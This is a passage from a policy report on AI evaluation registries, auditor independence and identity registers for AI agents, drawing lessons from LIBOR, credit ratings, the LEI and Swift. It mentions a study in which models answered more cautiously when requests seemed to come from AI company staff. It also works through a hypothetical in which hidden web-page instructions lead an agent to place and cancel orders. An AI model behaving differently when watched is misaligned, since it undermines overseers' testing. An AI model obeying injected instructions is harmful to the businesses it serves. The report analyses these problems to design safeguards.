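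A subsidiary of the exchange group ICE took over LIBOR in 2014, but better governance couldn't fix the shortage of bank loans to base the rates on. The UK regulator said that for one of the rates, the panel banks had made only 15 suitable transactions in 2016. It phased LIBOR out, and by 2024 nobody was using it, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions* (2025). The main replacement for dollar LIBOR is based on the interest paid on actual overnight loans.

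### The Hayes and Palombo ruling

Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, was one of nine people convicted after the UK's Serious Fraud Office investigated LIBOR and Euribor, its euro equivalent. In 2015 a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and an appeal court cut the sentence to 11. He served five and a half, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions*. Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, was sentenced to four years in 2019 over Euribor.

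Hayes admitted asking submitters for figures that would help his trades. He argued that a bank could often borrow at any of several rates, and that he had only asked for a favourable figure within that range. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) that this was wrong. A LIBOR submission was an opinion, so it was false only if the submitter didn't hold that opinion, and that was for the jury to decide. The court quashed both men's convictions, although it said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. The Serious Fraud Office did not seek a retrial. Five other convictions may also be unsafe, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters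 concluded* (2025).

The ruling shows how hard it is to punish someone for choosing a convenient figure from a reasonable range, though it was not an endorsement of what the traders did. In the example above, the bank that submitted 2.05 might honestly have believed that anything from 2.02 to 2.05 was correct. Submitting 2.02 would have lowered the rate to 2.0275%, a drop three quarters as large as the one from the false 1.95.

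AI developers have similar discretion over how they test a model. They can let it attempt each question once or several times, with or without a calculator or web search, and with more or less time to reason. Every resulting score is true, even if the developer tries all the combinations and submits only the best one. Because checking for false scores wouldn't prevent this, a registry has to make developers choose the test conditions before they know the results.

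### Which repairs carry over

| Repair to LIBOR | Counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|
| An independent administrator in place of the trade association | A registry whose managers don't answer to developers |
| Figures tied to real loans | Scores tied to the saved questions, answers and settings |
| Records that an auditor can check | Full logs, and continued access to the version tested |
| Outside audits of the banks | An auditor who repeats a sample of the tests |
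| Dropping rates with too few loans behind them | Retiring tests whose answers have leaked, or that nearly every model passes |
| A three-month delay in publishing each bank's figure | None for scores, since readers need to know whose they are |

The use of transaction evidence carries over particularly well to evaluation registries. LIBOR banks answered a hypothetical question about the rate at which they could borrow, but an AI test actually takes place, and someone else can usually rerun it. They can't once the developer withdraws the model, so the registry needs an agreement that gives auditors access to the model for a fixed period after withdrawal.

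Under LIBOR, other banks' figures diluted a false submission. An AI registry lacks this protection because it shows each developer's own score, so the developer gets the full benefit of any exaggeration.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time, and a model with a 17-point lead about 52%.

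In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 votes from the live site to look for unreleased models under false names. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, ten from Google and none from university laboratories. A developer could test many versions and publish only the best score in the public ranking.

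Picking the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because voters' choices involve luck. If chance moves a model's score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten identical copies will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. To test this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

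Private testing gives developers a second advantage because they see the prompts that visitors send to their models. The study estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. The Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 models to visitors, although it listed only 47 as retired.

The platform replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

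| Finding | Reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few developers test many versions privately | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could use it if there was capacity |
| Publishing only the best version raises scores | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive |
| Identical copies got different scores | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
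| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% | The researchers measured this on a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, not on the Arena |

LMArena was right that the gap between the identical copies could be noise, but a developer exploits such noise when it enters many versions and keeps the one that scores highest. LMArena's objections about the size of the effect are stronger. The paper's simulated gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ, and the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, though they disclosed this and Cohere had its own models on the leaderboard. Neither side disputes that choosing the best of many scores produces some bias at first, or that Meta tested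 far more versions than most developers.

LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Collecting new votes is a sensible way to correct for a lucky score, but it doesn't show how many versions a developer tried or address the extra data the developer gained from testing them. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena stood by its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models.

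By 2026 the Arena had become a substantial business. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this service had brought in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI's safety and had begun to take on that role. It added a ranking for alignment, which covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task.

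Several OpenAI models came near the top of the first alignment ranking. Khosla Ventures, one of the two lead investors in the October round, was also an early investor in OpenAI. Neither fact suggests that anyone altered the ranking. But the Arena now sells services to companies it ranks and shares an investor with one of them, so its own assurance of neutrality is no longer enough, and it needs the outside checks that the BBA lacked.

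### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of them. When OpenAI unveiled its o3 model that December, it reported a score of just over 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to Fortune (2025). Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known either, and a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong.

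Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalising that set. Epoch could test anyone's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the questions or publicly disclose OpenAI's role. Epoch had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

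None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Commenters on the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted a written commitment about how OpenAI had used the problems, rather than a verbal agreement. The simplest check was to compare scores on the problems OpenAI could see with scores on the withheld set. If a model scored 25% on the problems its developer could see and 5% on the withheld ones, readers would have good reason to suspect the answers had leaked into its training. If the scores were similar, the funding would matter much less.

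Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. A registry could require the same disclosures for every test. It shouldn't ban developers from funding tests, because good tests are expensive and independent funding is scarce.

### What a registry should record

| Record | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The test plan, before the test starts | A developer choosing the most flattering settings afterwards |
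| Every run, including failed and abandoned ones | A developer submitting only its best result |
| The exact model version | A developer testing a special version that customers never get |
| The tester's access, tools and time | A weak test that finds no danger because it barely looked |
| Who paid, who owns the questions and who has seen the answers | Hidden sponsors and leaked answers |
| Corrections, with the original entry beside them | Someone quietly rewriting the record |

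Selective reporting is especially dangerous in safety tests, where one reassuring result may be enough to release a model. If a model passes a test only 30% of the time, a single run will usually reveal the problem. But a developer that can run the test ten times and choose which result to submit has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

Registering the plan first prevents this only if the developer hasn't already tried the test in private. The registry should therefore keep some questions secret until it has accepted the plan, then release them and give the test a number. If no result arrived by the deadline, the public would see an empty entry under the developer's name.

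The registry can require developers to report only formal runs of registered tests. It shouldn't record every experiment, since developers test unfinished models constantly and many of the results are commercial secrets. For an unreleased model, it could publish the number of runs immediately and the scores when the model comes out. If the model is still unreleased after a year, the registry could publish the scores then.

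Developers usually want high scores on tests, such as those in mathematics, but they want low scores on safety tests, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A developer could get a low score by giving the tester too little time or a version of the model that refuses to answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls on developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

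Evaluators can have good reasons to change a registered plan. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) recommends registering the terms of an evaluation before running it. It applied its own rules and logged 147 amendments. It also reports every negative result and four launches that the researchers halted because of defects. A rule against amendments would have forced them to continue with a faulty test or abandon the project. A dated log lets readers judge whether each change came before or after the results.

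*Every Eval Ever* (2026) is the closest thing to an evaluation registry so far. It provides a common format for evaluation results, tools to convert and check them, and a public collection to which anyone can contribute. The format includes the context readers need to interpret a score, but it doesn't reveal results that a contributor leaves out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which adds a layer for interpreting such reports, cites a draft protocol, PREP-Eval, for registering AI evaluations in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers studies of how people work with AI and warns about unpublished results, missing model versions and undisclosed funding.

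Developers lack a reason to register their tests. Medical researchers gained one in 2005, when leading journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that they hadn't registered in advance. Hospitals, insurers and government buyers could similarly refuse to consider AI test results without a registration number.

### Who chooses the auditor

Someone also has to check that the records are true. Bond investors have long relied on credit rating agencies for an outside judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid. The advantages are that everyone can see the rating for free and the borrower gives the agency confidential information. But the borrower can also take its business to an agency that rates more generously.

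The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. In 2015 Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle claims that it had inflated ratings to win business. Poor models and falling house prices also contributed, so the payment system doesn't explain every bad rating.

Letting developers shop around for an auditor makes it more likely that a serious fault will be missed, even if every auditor is honest. If three auditors each independently have a 30% chance of missing a fault, a developer that can try them in turn has a 66% chance of finding one that misses it. If somebody else assigns a single auditor, the chance is 30%.

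In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 28 September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that safety claims currently depend on developers' own tests or on assessors that the developers select. They propose a clearinghouse in which a federal body would oversee AI auditing firms, accredit those that met minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. Despite its name, the clearinghouse would not take on anyone's losses.

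In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar idea, a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never put it into effect. Critics argued that guaranteed work would give agencies less reason to do it well, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as having the government's approval. A clearinghouse could answer the first objection by repeating a sample of each auditor's tests and giving fewer assignments to auditors that missed faults.

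The bigger problem with the Federation's version is that developers could opt out. A developer that expected a bad result could hire its own auditor, unless customers or regulators accepted only audits assigned by the clearinghouse. Garcia and Siegel Singh also warn of growing partisan influence over federal agencies, and a federal clearinghouse would be exposed to it. The clearinghouse could reduce the opportunity for favouritism by choosing at random from qualified auditors with no recent ties to the developer, but the field is so small that few auditors may be eligible.

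Under the White House accord, developers still choose their own auditors. The six signatories, which include SpaceX, Meta and Nvidia, have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

| | Credit ratings | Federation's clearinghouse | White House accord |
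|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The borrower | The clearinghouse | The developer |
| Who pays? | The borrower | Developers that opt in | The developer |
| Who decides which firms qualify? | The SEC registers agencies | The clearinghouse accredits auditors | Each developer, so far |

The deadlines also fall in an awkward order. The six companies must have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, a month after they hire their auditors. Each developer could therefore choose and pay its auditor, then write the standards the auditor has to check.

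Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then be hired to assess them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both articles come from people in the auditing business, who would profit from stricter requirements, but the gap they describe is real. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which doesn't sell audits, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI plans to certify auditors, but the developers setting it up are among the companies the auditors would assess.

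Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with much the same access as the company's own risk staff. They could publish their findings, although Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports two criticisms. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks the right to remove material defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors would befriend the people they assess. But Chiodo also says auditors need access to staff more than documents, and an auditor who visits once a year will get little of it. Rotating the evaluators every few months would be a reasonable compromise.

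Even a fully independent auditor may not see a model's normal behaviour. Krywko describes an experiment by the research group Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the request appeared to come from an AI company's employees. A registry should therefore record what information about the tester was available to the model, and auditors should repeat some tests while posing as ordinary users.

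A registry could also make it harder for AI developers to quietly replace an inconvenient auditor. Public companies in the United States must report a change of auditor within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. If AI developers had to file the same notice, and also disclose the auditor's fee and any other work the auditor did for them, readers could see when a developer had dismissed an auditor shortly before a difficult report was due.

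## Identity registers for models and agents

A good test score is useful to a clinic only if the clinic can tell that it is using the model that was tested. When a model acts as an agent, the businesses it deals with may also want to know who runs it and who will pay for its mistakes. Banks once had a similar problem with companies because no worldwide system identified them.

### The Legal Entity Identifier

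When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it consisted of nearly 3,000 legal entities. A bank could list the same Lehman subsidiary under different names in different computer systems. To find out how much it stood to lose, the bank had to match the names by hand and then work out which subsidiaries belonged to the group. To fix this, the G20 governments backed the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that refers to the same company in every database.

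The Legal Entity Identifier system has three tiers. At the top, a Regulatory Oversight Committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions sets policy. It oversees the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit established in 2014, which accredits the organisations that issue identifiers, checks their data and publishes it. These issuers, which include Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange, compete to register companies.

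To get a code, the Leeds bakery from the earlier example chooses an issuer, pays a fee and submits its name, address, company number and any parent company. The issuer checks these details against official records and assigns the code. It calculates the last two characters from the other 18, so a computer can catch most typing errors. Anyone can challenge an entry. Issuers took an average of four days to close a challenge in February 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026).

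By the end of June 2026, official sources had fully confirmed the basic details in 87.9% of records, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). Ownership links were confirmed much less often. Where a company named a direct parent that also had a code, issuers had fully confirmed only 51.2% of the links, and another 42.6% were based on the company's own statement. A bank needs these links to add up what a group like Lehman owes it.

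The bakery has to renew its code every year, when the issuer checks its details again. If it doesn't, the issuer marks the record as lapsed, but the code still refers to the bakery. Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, said in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* that such codes remain valid. However, the address or owner on record may be out of date.

The bakery can also keep the same code if it moves to another issuer. In the second quarter of 2026, the Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing codes, and more than 2,200 existing codes moved to a newly accredited Croatian issuer. The companies kept the codes they already used in their contracts and reports.

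### Why many codes lapse

GLEIF counted 3.1 million legal entity identifiers (LEIs) belonging to active entities at the end of June 2026, of which about 1.18 million, or 38%, had lapsed. Japan had the highest renewal rate, at 89.8%, while 97.8% of Chinese LEIs went unrenewed. LEI Worldwide, a company that sells the identifiers, calculated that 60% of American LEIs and 55% of British ones had lapsed by April, compared with 15% in India.

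Indian companies have a stronger reason to renew because the central bank requires large borrowers to have a code. GLEIF (2024) credited that requirement with a surge in new Indian registrations. A-Team Insight reported that some rules elsewhere require supervised financial firms to renew their own codes but don't require their unsupervised customers to do so. For example, a manufacturer may get a code for one currency trade and then forget to renew it.

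The lack of a penalty for lapsing is a better explanation than competition between providers, which LEI Worldwide also blames. LEI Worldwide argues that the United States and Britain have the most providers, and that these providers care more about selling new codes than renewing old ones. This doesn't fit the American figures well, because GLEIF ranks the United States as the second most concentrated market in the world, after China.

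Few companies get a legal entity identifier unless a rule requires it. About 224,000 British entities have one, while the UK companies register lists more than five million companies. GLEIF's chief executive, Alexandre Kech, told Trade Treasury Payments that there was no adoption gap in capital markets, for which the code was created. He may be right, but the code is little help to a shop that wants to check an unfamiliar supplier, because the supplier probably doesn't have one.

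### What makes the register hard to capture

Anyone can download the whole LEI database for free. If GLEIF started hiding records or favouring certain companies, outsiders could compare the new version with older copies. An open database also makes it harder for its manager to sell privileged access.

Portability gives companies some protection against a bad issuer, because they can switch without losing their code. This protection is weak where they have few other issuers to choose from. On GLEIF's measure of how far a single issuer dominates a market, China scores 97.4% and Luxembourg 14.9%. GLEIF and the issuers are supposed to charge only enough to recover their costs, which leaves less profit to compete for, though resellers can add a markup.

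A committee of public authorities oversees GLEIF and can intervene if it neglects its duties. No single government controls the committee, but the companies that pay for legal entity identifiers have no seats on it.

The code's limited purpose may be its best protection. It identifies the company someone is dealing with without certifying that the company is honest or solvent, so a fraudster gains little by bribing an issuer for one. Issuers also don't have to judge how companies behave. An AI register that certified agents as safe would constantly have to judge how agents behave.

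### What agent identity systems identify

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if, for example, one of them has read a web page containing malicious instructions. The ID would combine a number for the system with a number for the instance. It would link to the system's documentation and past incidents, and to the IDs of any instances that this instance had created or that had created it. If an agent started 50 others to make scam phone calls, investigators could trace each one back to the original.

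The system would have to stop people from altering an ID in transit, forging one in a trusted company's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures and similar tools can prevent much of this, but they can't ensure that the linked information is accurate. Chan and colleagues noted that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it, so even a perfectly secure ID would have linked to an outdated description.

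NIST, the US standards institute, has started with agents inside organisations. In February, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) suggested a project on how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. Its premise, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is that a company should be able to identify each agent instead of letting them all share a login. NIST asked for comments on whether to build a demonstration, and its staff have since begun a series of blog posts on agent identity, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government itself had no unified way to identify agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital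 IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

GLEIF is more concerned with agents that deal with other companies. It already offers a digital credential, the verifiable LEI, that lets a company prove its identity and show who may act for it. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes an extra credential for agents. For example, a chief financial officer could authorise an agent to exchange currencies up to a set amount until a set date. When the agent sent an instruction, the payment company would check the chain of credentials linking the agent to the officer and the officer's company. It would then check the limits and whether anyone had revoked the authority. The agent would never need the bank password of the officer's company. GLEIF hasn't settled whether one agent should be able to pass its authority to another.

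GLEIF prefers to identify who authorised an agent because the agent itself is hard to identify. Its model, tools and instructions can all change, and it may consist of several smaller agents. Kech (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, adds that methods for identifying the underlying model are not yet in production and wouldn't show who is accountable anyway. This argument is good for payments, where the other side mainly needs to know whom to bill, but weaker for safety. If testers find a dangerous flaw in one version of a model, a list of companies that operate agents won't show which of them are using that version.

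The card networks already run systems for agents that shop. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 with partners including Cloudflare and Microsoft, and has processed live purchases by agents since December 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a special payment token and can record what the customer authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol also records the customer's instructions, either for one purchase or as rules for the agent to follow later.

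| System | Status | What it identifies | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' IDs | Proposed | The running instance and the system behind it | That the linked information is accurate, or that the instance will keep behaving well |
| NIST's project | Under consultation | An agent within an organisation | That the agent will use its access as intended |
| GLEIF's agent credential | Proposed | The company and officer who authorised the agent, and its limits | Which model is running, or whether its choices within the limits are sensible |
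| Visa and Mastercard | In use | A recognised agent and its permission to pay | That the agent bought what the customer really wanted |
| Web Bot Auth | In use | The company that operates the agent | Which model it uses or whom it is acting for |

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat proof of good behaviour as a separate job, which they call certification. They warn that certifiers can be incompetent or captured, and cite TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe often failed to make the checks it advertised, and one study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This may be because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal.

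An identity system also does little against an agent that breaks in. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it in July 2026, but a hacker's agent, or a test agent trying to avoid detection, has no reason to show its credentials. Identity systems are most useful when an agent needs permission to use a service.

### One agent from issue to appeal

Suppose an AI company hosts an agent that buys ingredients for the bakery in Leeds. In January the bakery's finance director uses its existing company credential to issue the agent a credential for orders of up to £2,000 each, valid until 31 March. A flour mill checks that the agent's credential is genuine and accepts the first order.

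In February the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions. It begins ordering flour from mills across the country and cancelling the orders after the lorries have left. Each order is below £2,000, so the credential passes every check.

One mill blocks the agent and reports its ID to the bakery and the AI company, and other mills do the same. Chan and colleagues describe a similar scenario in which the host notices several complaints about one ID, investigates, and can shut the agent down and tell its user. Each mill should attach the signed orders to its report, because a rival bakery could otherwise invent complaints.

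Several people can now act, with very different effects:

| Decision | Who makes it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the agent's orders | Each mill | Orders to that mill |
| Revoke the agent's credential | The bakery | All new orders that depend on the credential |
| Shut down the agent | The AI company | Everything that instance is doing |
| Cancel the bakery's company credential | The credential's issuer | Every agent that relies on it, including ones that did nothing wrong |

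The bakery should normally decide whether to revoke, since it gave the agent its authority and may have to pay for the lorries. The AI company can step in if the bakery doesn't answer. The issuer should cancel the company credential only if the bakery lied about its identity, lost control of its secret key or closed. If the issuer could cancel it for bad behaviour in general, it would have to judge every dispute between the bakery and its suppliers.

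The bakery revokes the agent's credential at noon, and the register adds it to a public list of revoked credentials. The register also notifies the AI company and mills with open orders, giving the time and reason. The revocation doesn't cancel orders placed before noon, so the parties need to know exactly when each mill last checked the credential. GLEIF wants further work on a minimal record of such checks to help settle who bears a loss.

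Some mills may not notice the revocation immediately. According to GLEIF, a computer can check a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has recent copies of their status, but needs several seconds to fetch the status of each one afresh. American consumers make about 28 million purchases a day of the kind that agents might handle, such as taxi rides and groceries. One server could check them all in about eight hours at a millisecond each, but at five seconds each the checks would occupy more than 1,600 servers all day.

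Sellers will therefore rely on saved copies. If the mills update their copies every hour and the agent places two orders a minute, it could place up to 120 more orders after noon, worth as much as £240,000. Sellers could reduce the risk by checking the register again before any large order.

Suppose the issuer also cancels the bakery's company credential, and the bakery argues that most of the orders came from someone who had copied its agent's ID. Chan and colleagues warn that forged or stolen IDs could lead to false accusations. They say investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Their 2025 paper leaves open when to revoke a certificate and what recourse people should have if it is wrong.

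The bakery could appeal to an outside arbitrator, as under Markit's commitments. It would have 14 days to appeal after seeing the issuer's evidence, and the issuer would have to prove its case. A temporary suspension might be justified in the meantime, but it should expire automatically after a few days. If the bakery won, the issuer would restore the credential and correct the public record, and everyone who had received the first notice would receive a second.

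### A gate to the economy

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a much more powerful register. Governments would require agents to register before taking part in the economy, and revoking registration would act as a "legal kill switch". They argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They also fear that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could destabilise the economy.

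A compulsory register would solve the problem of low uptake, which the LEI's history suggests is serious. But whoever ran it could shut a company's agents out of ordinary trade. Blycha and colleagues list the registry's governance among their open questions, and they should settle that question before any government makes registration compulsory.

Chan and colleagues recommend a more cautious approach. Governments could require IDs for activities with large effects, such as big financial transactions. Other services could limit how fast unidentified agents send requests, but should still let them in. People who run agents on their own computers need particular protection, because they may have no company to vouch for them and might have to switch to a large provider. A free, automatic service could issue their IDs, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites.

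Since 2018, EU investment firms have generally had to obtain a client company's LEI before trading for it. The requirement does limited harm because almost any genuine company can get an LEI cheaply, whatever its competitors or the issuer think of it. An agent register could work the same way if it confirmed only who was responsible for an agent and left claims about safety to separate certifiers. Each website could then decide which certifiers to trust.

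*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats systems for identifying and authorising agents as an emerging kind of financial market infrastructure. If that is right, the PFMI's rule on fair and open access is a sensible starting point for an identity register. The register would also need issuers in several countries, so that no single government could exclude a company everywhere.

### Privacy

A company's name and address are usually public, but an agent's activities can reveal a lot about the person using it. If someone's agent showed the same ID to a pharmacy, a political party and a divorce lawyer, those organisations or anyone who bought their data could link the visits. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies tracking people across websites. They also warn that governments could force AI companies to reveal users' names, and that attackers could use IDs to find valuable targets.

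An agent could use a different ID on each website, but then the websites couldn't tell that the same agent was misbehaving on all of them. As a compromise, the AI company could keep a private record of which IDs belong to the same agent, act on complaints about any of them, and reveal the user's name only under a court order. People would still have to trust the AI company, and anyone who stole the record could expose all its users.

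The register doesn't need to hold all this information. The flour mill has to know that the agent may spend £2,000, and cryptography can prove this without revealing the bakery's full limit. Revocation checks can also leak information, because if every website checked with the issuer each time an agent visited, the issuer would learn every site the agent used. Websites can avoid this by downloading the whole list of revoked credentials, although their copy will be slightly out of date.

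### When a vendor's protocol becomes the standard

Companies often stand to profit if the identity systems they promote become standard. Cloudflare promotes Web Bot Auth and also sells the service that many websites use to block bots. Nvidia's agent safety platform, announced in September 2026, combines controls on agents' identity and authority with optional hardware monitoring, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). Nvidia sells hardware, so it would gain if customers came to see that monitoring as essential. Blycha and colleagues' proposal relies on two protocols of their own. GLEIF isn't neutral either, since it recommends tying agents to the codes it oversees.

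GLEIF is at least open about a related conflict. It lists five candidates to run the software that decides whether each payment may go ahead: the buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity provider such as GLEIF itself, a specialist start-up or the buyer. It notes that each has reasons to want the job.

Vendors can still help. Visa was handling agents' purchases before NIST had published its concept paper, and a standard based on a working system may have fewer mistakes than one designed by a committee. But customers may be unable to leave later. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that large platforms could trap users by making their services work best with their own agents. They call for open technical standards and for regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

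A protocol's openness in practice depends more on whether competitors can issue credentials that websites will accept, and whether customers can switch issuers without losing their identities, than on whether the protocol is published. A card network could publish its technical rules and still decide alone which agents to approve. The LEI is mostly open in this sense, because its format is an international standard and companies can keep their codes when they switch issuers.

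Vendors could hand control of their protocols to a standards body. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced in April 2026 that it would develop standards for agents. But its leading members include large technology and payment companies, so the same firms could dominate its discussions. As a safeguard, regulators could require the largest payment networks and platforms to accept credentials from any accredited issuer on the same terms as their own.

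## Government pressure on a neutral utility: Swift and sanctions

A government can order an identity register to hand over its records or to cut off a company. Swift, the Belgian network that carries payment messages between banks, has faced both demands since 2001, sometimes from governments that disagreed with each other. It describes itself as neutral, and for most of that time it has said that it obeys EU law and does not act on anyone else's political wishes.

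### US access to payment records after 2001

A Swift payment message typically names the payer, the recipient, their banks and the amount. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury wanted to search these messages for people financing terrorism. Swift then had two data centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, and each stored a copy of every message for 124 days. A payment from Leeds to Ghent therefore left a copy in Virginia, where the Treasury could demand it with an administrative subpoena, which needs no judge's approval.

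The Treasury issued dozens of these subpoenas under US emergency economic powers. They covered large batches of messages, not just the records of named suspects. Swift negotiated some limits. Analysts could search the data only as part of a terrorism investigation, and Swift's representatives and an outside auditor could check the searches. US officials credited the programme with helping to catch a planner of the 2002 Bali bombings. But the banks' customers knew nothing about it until American newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

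That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that Swift had broken Belgian law, but it cleared the company in 2008 after a longer investigation. Meanwhile, Swift had decided to build a data centre in Switzerland. From the end of 2009 it stopped storing copies of intra-European messages in the United States, so the Treasury needed Europe's consent to keep searching them.

The European Parliament rejected a temporary deal in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. A revised EU-US agreement took effect that August. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request, overseers can block individual searches, and the Treasury must delete data it hasn't used within five years. The agreement gave the searches a public legal basis, but the checks were weak at first. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that the agency had approved requests too vague to verify properly.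 In 2013, after leaks by Edward Snowden suggested that US intelligence had also accessed Swift's data by other means, the Parliament voted to ask for the agreement's suspension, but the European Commission kept it in force.

### Iran, Russia and Israel, 2012 to 2016

American campaigners also wanted Swift to disconnect Iran's banks because of the country's nuclear programme. Swift resisted for years and acted only when the EU passed a law for the purpose, according to GMA News. In March 2012 Swift's chief executive, Lazaro Campos, promised to cut off the banks "the moment the wording is clear", as Treasury & Risk reported. EU Regulation 267/2012 then prohibited messaging companies from serving the Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned, and Swift disconnected those banks.

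The United States passed a law later in 2012 that allows the president to sanction financial messaging services. FDD (2018), in a memo supporting sanctions on Iran, describes the law as intentionally broad and points out that Swift's directors represent its shareholder banks. A threat against those directors could therefore worry some of the world's largest banks without stopping the network, which American banks also use.

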